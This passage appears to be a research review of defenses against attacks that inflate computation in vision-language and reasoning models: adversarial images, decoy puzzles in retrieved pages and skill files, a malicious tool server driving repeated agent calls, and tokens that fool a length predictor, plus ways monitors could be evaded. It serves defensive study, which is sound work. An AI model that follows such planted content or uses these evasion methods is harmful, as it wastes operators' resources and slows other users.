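A transformation that fails to stop an attack could still help detect it. JPEG compression shortened Qwen3-VL's answers to ordinary MS-COCO images by only 1.6% on average, but it shortened answers to attack images by about a quarter, from roughly 849 tokens to 642 if answers to ordinary images average 403. An operator could run the model on the original and compressed versions of an image and flag the request if the original leads to a much longer answer. Feature squeezing uses a similar comparison to detect attacks on image classifiers.

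*ChronoPatch* tested the transformations only as a way to weaken attacks. It does not report how often the change in length would flag an attack or an ordinary image, and its averages are not enough to work this out. An average change of 1.6% could combine large increases for some ordinary images with large decreases for others.

Random sampling makes the comparison harder. Suppose the logarithm of the length of repeated answers about the same image has a standard deviation of 0.3, meaning that lengths vary by roughly 30%. The logarithm of the ratio between the lengths of two random answers would then have a standard deviation of 0.42. Quantization produced the largest average ratio, 1.45, whose logarithm is only 0.37. An operator would need to average about seven pairs of answers per request to catch half the attacks with a 1% false positive rate.

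Answering even a single pair of original and transformed images would raise an ordinary request from 403 tokens to about 800. For an attack, the answer to the transformed image would add at least 586 tokens, more than the roughly 446 added by the attack itself. Using only the transformed image would take fewer tokens, but it might reduce the quality of answers that depend on fine detail.

The comparison would take much less computation if it used only values available after prefill, before the model generates either answer. One candidate is the predicted output length, which some servers already compute for another purpose.

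### How length predictors work

If a server handles requests in order of arrival, one long answer can delay many short ones. Handling requests with short answers first reduces the average waiting time, but the server then has to estimate the length of each answer in advance.

Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026), in *Jumping the Line*, describe how a system called TRAIL makes this estimate. The language model processes the prompt, and TRAIL averages the internal vectors of all the input tokens at one layer. A small network, called a probe, converts this average into probabilities for a set of length ranges. The predicted length is

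n̂(x) = Σ q_k × c_k

where q_k is the probability of range k and c_k is a representative length for it. TRAIL then updates the prediction as the model generates tokens.

Other predictors don't use the model's internal state. Wang and colleagues describe systems that ask the language model to estimate the length of its own answer, and others that train a separate small model, such as BERT, to predict the length from the prompt. *AugServe* (2025) trained a BERT model with 110 million parameters to sort requests into 50-token ranges. The model chose the right range for 85% of requests in one dataset and 65% in another. *BeLLMan* (2025) predicted the length of summaries of technical papers with an average error of 36 words, taking 50 milliseconds per prediction.

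Length predictors keep improving, and *MAPS* (2026) reports average errors 11% and 21% below those of two earlier methods. But they still cannot remove the variation in length between repeated answers to the same prompt, which *Beyond Prediction* (2026) found to be large in conversation, programming and reasoning. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* therefore argues that schedulers should predict a distribution of lengths for each request, not a single number.

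### Using predicted length to detect attacks

An operator could flag requests with a high predicted length. *ReasoningBomb* provides some evidence that length predictors respond to attacks, since it uses one to train its attack. The predictor estimates the length of the reasoning from the target model's internal state after the last prompt token. Given two prompts, it correctly identified the one that would lead to longer reasoning in 71% of cases. That was accurate enough to guide the training, but a detector with the same accuracy would flag many ordinary requests for long answers.

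The alternative is to compare the predicted length with the actual one and flag outputs that are much longer than predicted. This works only during or after generation, but it could avoid flagging ordinary requests for long outputs if their predicted length is also long. The comparison seems well suited to AutoDoS prompts, which state a short target length but lead to far longer outputs. No published work seems to have tested this gap as a way to detect inputs that inflate output length or computation.

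Judging by existing error rates, the margin would probably have to be wide. *AugServe* predicted the wrong range for 15 to 35% of requests. If half of those errors were underestimates, flagging every output that exceeded its predicted range would give a false positive rate of 7.5 to 17.5%. To set a margin, an operator would need to know the probability and maximum size of underestimates, which *MAPS* reports separately from the average error.

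Suppose the operator flags outputs more than four times as long as predicted, to allow for the two- to fourfold spread that Wang and colleagues found in repeated answers to one prompt. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B in the LingoLoop experiments, a correct prediction of 67 tokens would put the limit at 268, far below the average of 1,020 under attack. For Qwen3-VL-8B in *ChronoPatch*, a correct prediction of 403 would put the limit at 1,612, above the output cap of 1,024, so the test could never flag an attack on that model.

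A length predictor that reads only the text prompt cannot be misled by an altered image. But it gives the same prediction for every image sent with the same question, so it would miss the large differences in ordinary answer length between images. A predictor that uses the model's internal state after it has processed the image could account for those differences, but an attack might then raise the predicted length along with the actual length.

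Attackers can also target the predictor. Dai and colleagues added 20 tokens to text prompts to make TRAIL's probe predict a shorter answer, so that the altered requests would get ahead of other users' requests. This lowered predicted lengths by up to 83.4%, while the actual lengths changed much less. The altered requests finished up to 1.53 times as fast on average. Choosing the tokens required full access to the model and the probe.

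Using this method to hide a long request from a threshold on predicted length would widen the gap between predicted and actual output length. *ReasoningBomb* trains its prompts to raise the predicted length, so a test of that gap might miss them. An operator would need both tests to cover both kinds of attack, and would get false positives from each. Dai and colleagues tested two other defenses, setting a minimum predicted length and grouping predictions into broad ranges. Grouping reduced the advantage that altered requests gained in the queue, but it does not identify which requests are attacks.

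## Tests of monitors that watch generation as it runs

A generation monitor checks the response itself instead of predicting it from the request, as an input detector must. It can therefore in principle catch an attack whether the cause is a pixel pattern, a patch or a text prompt. However, the service still uses computation on every token generated before the monitor stops the output. LingoLoop's outputs on Qwen2.5-VL-3B are about 1,020 tokens long, so stopping them after 150 tokens would save about 85% of the decoding.

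Anyone who receives an output can check it for repeated phrases, but only the model's operator can read the probabilities and internal vectors the model computes for each token.

### Signals a monitor can read

Most attacks lower the probability of EOS, which the model computes at every step. A single low value is weak evidence of an attack, because EOS is improbable in the middle of any sentence. Fu and colleagues had a model describe 10,000 photographs and grouped the EOS probabilities by the part of speech of the preceding word. Since EOS mostly follows punctuation, a monitor should compare probabilities only at places where the text could end.

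The pattern is similar across models. When Fu and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-VL-3B using part-of-speech statistics from three other models, outputs averaged 901 to 921 tokens, close to the 927 with the model's own statistics and well above the 844 with uniform suppression. Statistics from English captions also helped with Chinese outputs. A monitor might therefore need little recalibration for a new model. But a low EOS probability after a full stop is ambiguous, because it would also be expected when a model is halfway through a detailed description. None of these experiments measured the error rates of a detector based on this signal.

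*Entropy* measures the model's uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ p_i × log₂ p_i

where p_i is the probability of token i. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely. Gao and colleagues designed verbose images to raise it. On BLIP-2, raising entropy alone lengthened captions from 9 tokens to 140, more than suppressing EOS alone did (119).

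A monitor could also track the size and variability of the model's hidden states, the vectors that represent each token inside the network. Fu and colleagues mixed ordinary and loop-inducing images in batches of 20. As the share of loop-inducing images rose, the average size of the hidden states and its variance both fell, while the outputs became longer and more repetitive. These are averages over a batch, so they don't show whether a monitor could recognize a single attack.

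Attacks can also change which parts of the picture influence the answer. Gao and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the influential regions. The highlighted area was mostly a single object in ordinary images but spread over the whole picture in verbose images. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar spread with Hidden Tail, but in *ChronoPatch* the highlighted area shifted toward the attacker's patches. All three papers show example pictures but give no detection rates. Grad-CAM needs gradients, which ordinary generation doesn't compute, so running it on every request would add a lot of computation.

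Long descriptions of altered images often mention objects that aren't there. Gao and colleagues measured the share of sentences that mentioned at least one such object.

| Model | Ordinary images | Verbose images |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 13% | 84% |
| BLIP-2 | 11% | 35% |
| InstructBLIP | 38% | 75% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 20% | 52% |

On MS-COCO, flagging every sentence that mentions an object absent from the picture would work fairly well for BLIP, but it would flag more than a third of InstructBLIP's ordinary sentences. The monitor would also need a way to identify what the picture contains. Gao and colleagues used a separate image segmentation model for that, which adds computation and makes its own mistakes.

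### Attacks that move the same signal in opposite directions

Verbose images and LingoLoop both suppress EOS, but they change the hidden states in opposite ways. Verbose images increase the nuclear norm of the hidden-state matrix, a quantity that grows when the vectors are longer or point in more varied directions. LingoLoop shrinks the vectors to promote loops.

Attacks can also either raise or lower a model's uncertainty. In *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models*, a different team, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), built RECITE, an attack that makes a model repeat a word or sentence. During the loop, the top token's probability tended to rise and its lead over the runner-up grew. These changes would normally lower entropy, whereas verbose images aim to raise it.

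The table combines what each attack was designed to change with what its authors observed.

| Signal | Verbose images | LingoLoop | RECITE | Hidden Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOS probability | lower | lower | not reported | lower |
| Certainty about the next token | lower | not reported | higher | not reported |
| Hidden states | more varied | smaller, more uniform | not reported | not reported |
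| Influence of image regions | spread out | not reported | not reported | spread out |
| Repetition in visible text | some, on newer models | high | high | little |

A monitor that flags only high entropy would miss RECITE, and one that flags only low entropy would miss verbose images. Tests of hidden-state size have the same problem. The older sponge method, which Gao and colleagues used as a comparison, works by making internal activations larger, so a test for unusually small vectors would miss it.

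Testing a signal for both extremes requires only a slightly stricter threshold than testing for one. If the signal follows a bell curve on ordinary outputs, a one-sided test with 1% false positives has its threshold 2.33 standard deviations from the average, and a two-sided test needs 2.58. Adding signals tightens the thresholds more, because five separate tests at 1% each could together flag up to 5% of ordinary outputs, and an operator who wants 1% overall would have to make each test stricter.

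Gao and colleagues optimized verbose images for high entropy and varied hidden states. They reported the effect on output length but not the resulting entropy or hidden-state variation, so it is unknown how far these signals move from their ordinary range.

### Measuring repetition

The repetition ratio needs no access to the model's internals. For sequences of n tokens, it is

rep-n = 1 − distinct sequences / total sequences

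Suppose each word is one token and the output is "a dog runs past a dog runs past a dog runs past". These 12 tokens contain nine overlapping four-token sequences, of which four are distinct. Rep-4 is 1 − 4/9, or about 56%.

Short sequences also recur in normal writing. The phrase "a red bus and a blue car and a green van" contains "and a" twice, which gives it a rep-2 of 10%, but no four-token sequence recurs, so its rep-4 is zero. Rep-4 is therefore better at distinguishing loops from normal writing.

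*ChronoPatch* measured rep-4 on two image collections.

| Model | MS-COCO, ordinary | MS-COCO, attack | Flickr30K, ordinary | Flickr30K, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 0.01% | 2.6% | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.4% | 29.5% | 0.5% | 28.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 8.1% | 65.8% | 9.9% | 58.3% |

Repetition rose sharply only on the two models whose outputs came close to the length cap. LLaVA's answers grew by 45% with almost no looping, so a repetition test would miss nearly all of the attacks on LLaVA, though each one wastes comparatively little computation.

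The averages also don't show how many outputs a monitor could catch. Qwen3-VL's 29.5% could mean that three outputs in ten loop almost from start to finish, or that every output repeats itself a little. The first pattern would be much easier for a monitor to detect.

### Stopping when the text repeats

*ChronoPatch* tested an early-stopping rule on 100 pairs of ordinary and attack images per model. The rule checked the last 128 tokens and ended generation if their rep-4 reached 30%. It cut off only 29 of the 100 attack outputs on Qwen3-VL and 26 of the 100 on InternVL3.

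For Qwen3-VL, the likely reason is that most of the long outputs didn't loop. If those 29 outputs were almost entirely repeated text, they would account for nearly all of the model's average rep-4 of 29.5%, and the other 71 would be long but hardly repetitive.

InternVL3 needs another explanation. Even if all 26 stopped outputs had a rep-4 of 100%, the other 74 would have to average at least 54% to produce the overall figure of 65.8%, assuming that these images resemble the larger set. The loops were probably too long for the window. A window of 128 tokens contains 125 four-token sequences, and text that repeats every P tokens contains P distinct ones, so its rep-4 within the window is

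1 − P/125

This reaches 30% only if P is 87 or less. A paragraph of 120 tokens repeated up to the cap would have a rep-4 of about 88% over the whole output, but only 4% in any window. A longer window would catch such loops but would stop them later.

The paper reports that the rule reduced average attack length by 27% on Qwen3-VL and 36% on InternVL3. The 36% figure doesn't fit the count of stopped outputs. Cutting 26 of 100 equally long outputs to zero length would reduce the average by only 26%, and InternVL3's attack outputs were nearly all close to the cap in the main experiment. Either the attack was much weaker in this test, or the 36% figure or the count is wrong.

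*ChronoPatch* does not report how many ordinary outputs the rule cut off, so the rule's false positive rate is unknown. The average repetition ratios give a rough upper limit for a similar rule applied to the whole text. Qwen3-VL's ordinary outputs average 0.39%, so at most 1.3% of them can have a rep-4 of 30% or more. For InternVL3, which averages 8.07%, the limit is 27%. The window rule could stop more outputs than this, because a list or table with recurring wording can fill one window even if the rest of the answer is varied.

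Some of these stops would not harm users, because ending an ordinary answer that is stuck in a loop removes only repeated text and saves computation. More false positives are therefore acceptable from a monitor that only ends the output than from one that blocks the user's account.

Loops also rarely end by themselves, so an operator has little reason to wait for a well-established one to finish. Gao, Zhang and colleagues took RECITE outputs that had reached 500 tokens and let them continue. When the model was repeating a single word, 93% to 100% of outputs reached the maximum length, depending on the model and version of the attack. When it was repeating a sentence, the share was at least 83% for every model except LLaVA-13B, where it fell to 44% in one version of the attack.

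Fu and colleagues tested a simpler filter on 50 finished LingoLoop outputs. It flagged an output if any sequence of n tokens occurred more than five times.

| Sequence length n | Outputs flagged |
|---|---|
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 7 | 36% |

They conclude that no single value of n works for every kind of loop. But a smaller n always catches at least as much, because a seven-token sequence that occurs six times contains three-token sequences that also occur at least six times. A larger n would be preferable only if it produced fewer false positives, which this test couldn't measure because it included no ordinary outputs. The fixed repetition count is another weakness, since a passage longer than about 170 tokens cannot occur six times under a 1,024-token cap.

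### Monitoring hidden states and activations

Fu and colleagues also tested whether small hidden states can be used to detect LingoLoop attacks. They averaged the size of the hidden states over each output and flagged the output if the result was more than N standard deviations below the average for ordinary images. The test used 50 ordinary images and 50 attack images.

| N | True positive rate | False positive rate |
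|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 58% |
| 1 | 76% | 36% |
| 2 | 56% | 12% |
| 3 | 38% | 4% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.78. The strictest setting misses most attacks, and if one request in 100 were an attack, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Output length alone would do better against this attack on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where nearly every attack output came close to the cap.

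The false positive rates suggest that the baseline was badly calibrated. If all four rates are right, the average and standard deviation did not come from the 50 ordinary images in the test, because the rates imply that those images' values have a standard deviation at least 25% larger than the one used. Better calibration would change the false positive rate at each value of N but leave the ROC curve the same, because it would only move the threshold.

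The main attraction of an internal signal is that it might reveal an attack before the output becomes long. This test didn't measure early detection because it averaged over complete outputs. To catch an attack early, a monitor would need to perform well on the first 50 or 100 tokens.

*Breaking the Loop* (2025) obtained better results on text models by comparing internal states with one another. For each token, its monitor, RecurrentDetector, records which neurons are active in the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The similarity of two tokens is the share of neurons that are either active for both or inactive for both. During a loop, the model nearly repeats its earlier states. The highest similarity between a token and any other token then rose above 0.95, compared with about 0.85 in text without loops.

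The monitor starts once an output reaches 400 tokens. It takes the highest similarity for each token and passes these values to a small neural network that decides whether to stop generation. Each decision takes 0.36 milliseconds, much less than generating a token.

| Text model | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.6% | 1.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 100% | 2.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 97.1% | 3.8% |
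| Gemma 2 2B | 91.6% | 5.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.0% | 0% |
| Average | 82.9% | 2.6% |

The averages don't show that the monitor did well on four models but missed 40 to 50% of the loops on two others. The paper suggests that newer models have more consistent activation patterns, but age doesn't explain why the results were much better on Vicuna 7B and 13B than on Llama 2.

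If one request in 100 were an attack, about a quarter of the alarms would be correct at the average rates. The true share could be higher because the monitor starts at 400 tokens, the 78th percentile of answer lengths in a collection of real conversations, and most ordinary answers would end before then. It could also be lower because the monitor checks again after each further token, which gives a long ordinary answer many chances to trigger it.

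These results may not hold for image inputs. The attack prompts were short strings of random tokens, refined until they caused loops, and all six models process only text. The monitor would also have to start earlier on many vision-language models. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 400 tokens is six times the ordinary output length.

### Repetition penalties and bans

An operator can also try to prevent loops by changing how the model selects tokens. A *repetition penalty* lowers the scores of tokens already used, typically by dividing positive scores by a number r slightly above 1 and multiplying negative scores by r. An *n-gram ban* stops the model from generating any sequence of n tokens more than once.

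Fu and colleagues tested both on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose default penalty was 1.05. The table gives the average output length over 100 images, with each output capped at 1,024 tokens.

| Setting | Ordinary | Verbose images | LingoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 1.05 | 68 | 328 | 1,024 |
| Penalty 1.10 | 66 | 265 | 1,024 |
| Penalty 1.15 | 81 | 445 | 1,024 |
| Penalty 1.05 and a ban on repeated pairs | 207 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

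None of these settings shortened LingoLoop's outputs, and the strictest one made verbose images much more effective. The ban also triples ordinary output length, so it would greatly increase the service's total computation even if attacks were rare.

The ban would also make a repetition monitor ineffective, because rep-2 and rep-4 are zero by definition when no pair of tokens can occur twice. LingoLoop outputs still ran to the cap, but without the repeated token sequences that such a monitor detects.

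*ChronoPatch* found penalties far more useful. A penalty of 1.2 shortened attack outputs by 45% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 66% on InternVL3-8B. If the attack outputs were as long before the penalty as in the main experiment, the shortened outputs would average about 512 and 345 tokens, roughly 1.3 times the length of ordinary outputs under the same penalty.

The strength of the penalty may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose the next token in a loop has a score of 30 and the best unused alternative has 26. A penalty of 1.15 reduces the first score to 26.1, and the loop continues. A penalty of 1.2 reduces it to 25, and the model takes the alternative. But if the looping token's score were 40, a penalty of 1.2 would reduce it to 33.3, still well above 26.

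RECITE loops seem to be of that stronger kind. Gao, Zhang and colleagues report that a penalty may make the repeated tokens slightly less likely at first, but the growing number of repetitions in the context soon outweighs it. Raising the sampling temperature didn't help either, because the alternative tokens had become too improbable. Fu and colleagues found that LingoLoop outputs still averaged more than 1,000 tokens at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0.

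How each attack makes its images also affects the comparison. The *ChronoPatch* search ran without repetition controls, and the study applied a repetition penalty only when testing the finished images. LingoLoop has full access to the model and directly suppresses EOS, so its outputs may stay long even when a penalty breaks up a loop. The two studies also used different models. Neither ran both attacks on one model with the same range of penalties, which a fair comparison would require.

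Penalties also affect ordinary answers. In the *ChronoPatch* test, the penalty changed the text of 94 out of 100 ordinary answers on Qwen3-VL and 51 on InternVL3. Average length hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only length might not notice. The paper doesn't measure whether the altered answers were worse. Penalties are most likely to cause errors in tasks that need repetition, such as copying a table or listing several objects of the same type.

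Gao, Zhang and colleagues propose a penalty that responds to recent repetition. It counts repeated segments of k tokens within a sliding window and changes the score l of the tokens in the most frequent segments to

l′ = l × (1 + α × f_max)

where f_max is the number of times the most frequent segment occurs and α sets the strength. As written, a positive α lowers negative scores but raises positive ones, so an implementation would have to treat positive scores differently. Unlike a fixed penalty, this one grows as a loop continues and hardly affects text without repeated segments.

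The method shortened RECITE outputs by more than 50% on average and by up to 95% in some cases. RECITE's single-word version made Qwen2.5-VL-3B generate 2,023 tokens, so halving that output would still leave it about 16 times the ordinary length. The average length of ordinary answers changed by at most 4% on the three models tested, but the *ChronoPatch* results show that stable length guarantees little about content. Gao, Zhang and colleagues warn that strong penalties can harm normal answers. The ordinary answers in this test were only 36 to 50 tokens long, and models that write several hundred tokens have more opportunity to repeat a phrase legitimately.

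### Model judges and guardrails

A second model could read the output and decide whether something has gone wrong. Fu and colleagues gave 50 LingoLoop outputs to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked them to choose the most likely cause from four options: an internal glitch, an attack in the prompt, an attack in the image, or not enough information to tell. Both models chose the internal glitch in all 50 cases, and did so again when also given the altered image.

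This test measured diagnosis rather than detection, because the instructions given to the judges already described the output as an anomaly and as "highly unusual and repetitive". An operator can end a looping output without knowing its cause, but the cause matters more when deciding whether to block the sender or remove the image from a database.

Fu and colleagues also tested models that screen conversations for unsafe content. Two versions of GuardReasoner-VL classified all 50 requests and responses as harmless, and Llama Guard 3 Vision classified all 50 samples as safe. These classifications are correct by the models' criteria, since a caption that repeats the word "striped" is not harmful.

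### Attacks without visible repetition

Some attacks are hard for a reader or a model judge to notice. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate the visible part of answers from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity and quality. The table gives the average of the three ratings.

| Model | Ordinary images | Verbose images | Hidden Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.72 | 4.08 | 4.75 |
| MiMo-VL | 4.67 | 2.34 | 4.29 |
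| Gemma3-4B | 4.09 | 1.59 | 3.68 |

A quality check would have a good chance of detecting verbose images on MiMo-VL and Gemma3. On Qwen2.5-VL, Hidden Tail answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, although the model generated 19 times as many tokens.

The same attack is easy to detect in the raw output. Its tail is one control token repeated, so a 128-token window inside the tail contains only one distinct four-token sequence and has a rep-4 of 99%. The test has to include the invisible tokens, as a length count does. Watching for one particular control token would not be enough, because Zhang and colleagues got similar results with seven different ones.

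Repetition tests fail altogether when the extra text is varied, as it is in most of the Qwen3-VL outputs that passed the early-stopping rule and in responses to fluent text prompts such as AutoDoS. Such text may look normal token by token, and its length may be the only reliable sign.

### Adaptive attacks

None of these monitors was tested against an adaptive attack. *ChronoPatch* applied its two generation-time defenses to images made before the defenses were in place. Fu and colleagues tested LingoLoop unchanged, and Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested their penalty against their own unmodified attack. *Breaking the Loop* trained and tested its monitor on prompts from the same generator, which used no information about the monitor.

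Existing results suggest that some monitors would be easy to avoid. For example, an attacker could drop the part of LingoLoop that shrinks the hidden states. This would remove the signal that the hidden-state monitor uses and shorten the output by only about a tenth.

An attacker may not need to know which monitor a service uses. A search guided by response length, like the one in *ChronoPatch*, would adapt to a monitor as it would to image compression, because it discards any image whose answer is cut short. The monitor can still help the service if it makes the search need many more queries.

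A useful adaptive test would hold the false positive rate constant and measure how many tokens an attacker can obtain per request before the monitor intervenes. RecurrentDetector makes no decision until 400 tokens have been generated, so an attacker can obtain at least that many on any model.

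## Costs that do not appear in the visible answer

A request can use a lot of computation even when the visible answer is short. The model may have written thousands of hidden reasoning tokens first, called a tool several times, or processed a very large image. The request may also have occupied memory that other users' requests were waiting for. A monitor that counts only visible tokens misses all of this.

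### Hidden reasoning

Many services don't show users the *reasoning tokens* that a model generates before its answer. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) studied applications that look up webpages or documents to answer a question. If an attacker adds a decoy puzzle to one of these sources, the model may solve it in its hidden reasoning and then answer the user's question as usual.

The table gives average token counts for 100 questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. The decoy added about 330 tokens to the input.

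| Model | Visible answer, ordinary | Visible answer, attack | Reasoning, ordinary | Reasoning, attack | Reasoning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 30 | 40 | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 20 | 40 | 160 | 6,120 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 20 | 150 | 2,940 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 40 | 220 | 4,450 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 | 390 | 100 | 140 | 2,870 | 20 |
| Mistral | 20 | 20 | 260 | 3,490 | 13 |

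The extra computation is obvious only in the number of reasoning tokens, which the company running the model can see but users and some application developers cannot. Under attack, o1's visible answers grew by about 10 tokens while its reasoning grew by about 7,300, and Claude 3.7's visible answers became shorter, so counting visible tokens would reveal almost nothing. Checking the answers for errors wouldn't help either, because all six models answered at least 97% of the attacked questions correctly.

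The ratio again depends heavily on the baseline. Across five sets of questions, o1 wrote between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens under attack, whether it normally wrote 160 or 1,300. The decoy therefore added a fairly constant number of tokens, but the ratio ranged from 6 to 46.

Images had a smaller effect. Kumar and colleagues paired 15 ordinary images with versions that contained extra material, such as text in a less common language or an unusual artistic style. Average reasoning length rose from 1,400 to 3,800 tokens on Kimi K2.6, from 900 to 2,000 on GPT-5 and from 1,200 to 1,800 on Sonnet 5. Fifteen pairs are a small sample, and part of the increase may be legitimate, since an image with more in it gives the model more to interpret.

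Newer models do not seem to resist the text attack better. On factual questions from FreshQA, another collection, GPT-5 used 3,610 reasoning tokens under attack and the older o3-mini used 2,180, although both normally used about 560. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

Hidden reasoning may also explain an odd result in *ChronoPatch*. On three commercial services, its altered images increased the length of visible answers by 38 to 82% but increased response times by 82 to 129%. If response time depended only on the number of visible tokens and a fixed overhead, it could not grow by a larger percentage than answer length. Extra reasoning would explain the difference, but so would a busier server, and a customer can't easily tell the two apart.

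### Signs that slow a robot

Text in a camera image can lengthen reasoning too. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, placed readable text in 3,000 road scenes and asked three vision-language models for a one-sentence driving decision. The text raised hypothetical conflicts and asked for reasoning that the real scene did not require. They tested four texts and ran every scene three times with each text and three times without it, for 216,000 runs in total. They also printed a sign on A3 paper and placed it about two meters from a robot's camera in an office.

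| Model | Slowdown in road scenes, by text | Slowdown with printed sign | Token ratio with printed sign | Slowdown with random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 1.15 to 2.24 | 4.74 | 4.85 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.81 to 3.11 | 2.06 | 2.71 | 1.04 |
| Gemma3 | 2.25 to 6.96 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 1.01 |

In tests on 100 scenes, random text barely changed response time, so the slowdown depends on the sign's wording rather than on the presence of more text in the picture.

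The size of the effect is less certain. In those 100 scenes, one of the four attack texts slowed Gemma3 by a factor of 16.75, although no text exceeded 6.96 in the full experiment. The same text slowed Kimi-VL by a factor of 4.54 in the smaller test and 2.24 in the full one. The smaller test compared average times, which a few extremely slow responses can inflate, and Han and colleagues found rare responses like that. The printed sign was tested in only one indoor setting.

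The study counts all generated tokens together, so it doesn't show how much of the increase a count of visible tokens would miss. This probably differs between models. The tested versions of Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL write out their reasoning, which an application can hide, before the answer. Gemma3 has no separate reasoning stage, and one of its responses under attack began by introducing an analysis with pseudocode and an ethical discussion. A length monitor would have a good chance of catching that response, because the prompt asked for a single sentence.

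The most direct measurement for a robot is the time each decision takes. In one example, a decision took 8.2 seconds and 115 tokens when the scene contained random text, and 47.7 seconds and 714 tokens when it contained an attack text.

### Tests of detectors on long reasoning

Han and colleagues suggest that a monitor could recognize a slow response from its opening words. They gave each word w a score based on how often it appeared near the start of long and short responses:

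score(w) = log[(count in long responses + 1) / (count in short responses + 1)]

The sum of the scores of the first 32 tokens roughly predicted total response time, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73 across 3,000 complete responses (1 would mean identical rankings). Generating 32 tokens took about three seconds, while some complete responses took more than 80, so an accurate monitor could save a lot of time.

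This correlation probably overstates how well such a monitor would work. The 3,000 responses came from attack candidates with very high or very low scores, and leaving out the middle scores makes a correlation look stronger. High-scoring words such as "ethical" and "pseudocode" also reflect the topics of these signs. Han and colleagues used the score to search for attacks and did not test it as a detector, so its false positive rate on ordinary scenes is unknown.

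Existing guardrails are poor at detecting inputs that inflate hidden reasoning. Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard flagged none of the decoys that Kumar and colleagues tested. *ReasoningBomb* tested a defense that flagged a prompt if either a perplexity filter or a GPT-4o judge did. This caught 0.2% of the attack's short puzzles. Adding a check on outputs raised the share to 1.6%, but the same two-stage defense caught every AutoDoS prompt.

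Kumar and colleagues also had GPT-4o filter the retrieved text before the reasoning model read it. When the decoy was closely related to the page's subject, filtering removed the extra reasoning but roughly halved accuracy, which had been 60% on the original pages. Paraphrasing the page left reasoning 1.5 times as long as usual and reduced accuracy to 40%. Both defenses may have removed or distorted information needed for the answer.

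### Tool calls

An agent, a model that works through a task in several steps, may generate many responses before it answers the user. A generation cap applies to each response separately, so the total output for the task can be many times the cap.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Their malicious tool server offered the same functions as the original and eventually returned the same result, but its messages first led the agent to call the tool repeatedly and write a long text in each call. They tested six models on 464 tasks from the ToolBench and BFCL benchmarks. The table gives the average number of output tokens per task for four of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

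| Model and benchmark | Ordinary tokens | Tokens under attack | Ratio | Ordinary success | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-3-32B, ToolBench | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 90.4% | 84.3% |

Success under attack counts only tasks that the agent solved after making the long calls, so the share of solved tasks may be higher than the last column shows.

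The model with the 658-fold increase had the shortest ordinary output. Across all twelve combinations, average output under attack ranged only from 57,255 to 90,298 tokens, while average ordinary output ranged from 87 to 1,298.

Nearly all the extra tokens were in the tool calls, so a count of the final answer would miss them. Checking each response separately could miss them too. The cap was 16,384 tokens per response, and the study gave a comparison attack six tool calls to match its own attack. Even the largest average total, divided over six calls, is about 15,000 tokens per call, below the cap. The operator therefore has to add up tokens over the whole task and record the number of calls.

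Hardware measurements confirm the extra computation. Total energy use for Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours. Peak use of the key-value cache, typically below 1% on ordinary tasks, rose to between 35 and 74%. The attack also reduced the throughput of an ordinary workload on the same server by about half on average.

Zhou and colleagues tested several detectors on these runs. A perplexity filter checked the user's request and the tool's first response, with its threshold set at the highest perplexity of any ordinary tool description. The attack text stayed well below it. The agent's model, when asked to watch for suspicious behavior, flagged less than 3% of the attacks. Two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, read the complete record of calls and also flagged less than 3%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the long calls look like a required part of the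 tool's procedure.

They recommend comparing an agent's behavior with its ordinary pattern of tool use, but did not test such a detector. It would probably work very well on these benchmarks, because every task came from a set that needed only one tool. Detection would be harder for agents that routinely make dozens of calls.

Counting only reasoning tokens is not enough for agents either. Kumar and colleagues also put decoys in skill files, which are reusable instructions for coding agents.

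| Agent | Output tokens, ordinary | Output tokens, attack | Reasoning tokens, ordinary | Reasoning tokens, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2,657 | 9,929 | 186 | 795 |
| Claude Code | 2,495 | 10,545 | 225 | 622 |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | 182 | 389 | 722 | 9,175 |

All three agents still passed every unit test. OpenCode worked on the decoy mainly in its reasoning. On Codex, reasoning grew by only 609 tokens and output by 7,272, partly because agents wrote extra programs to solve the decoy. An operator who tracked only reasoning tokens or only output tokens could miss most of the added tokens, depending on the agent.

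### Large images and video

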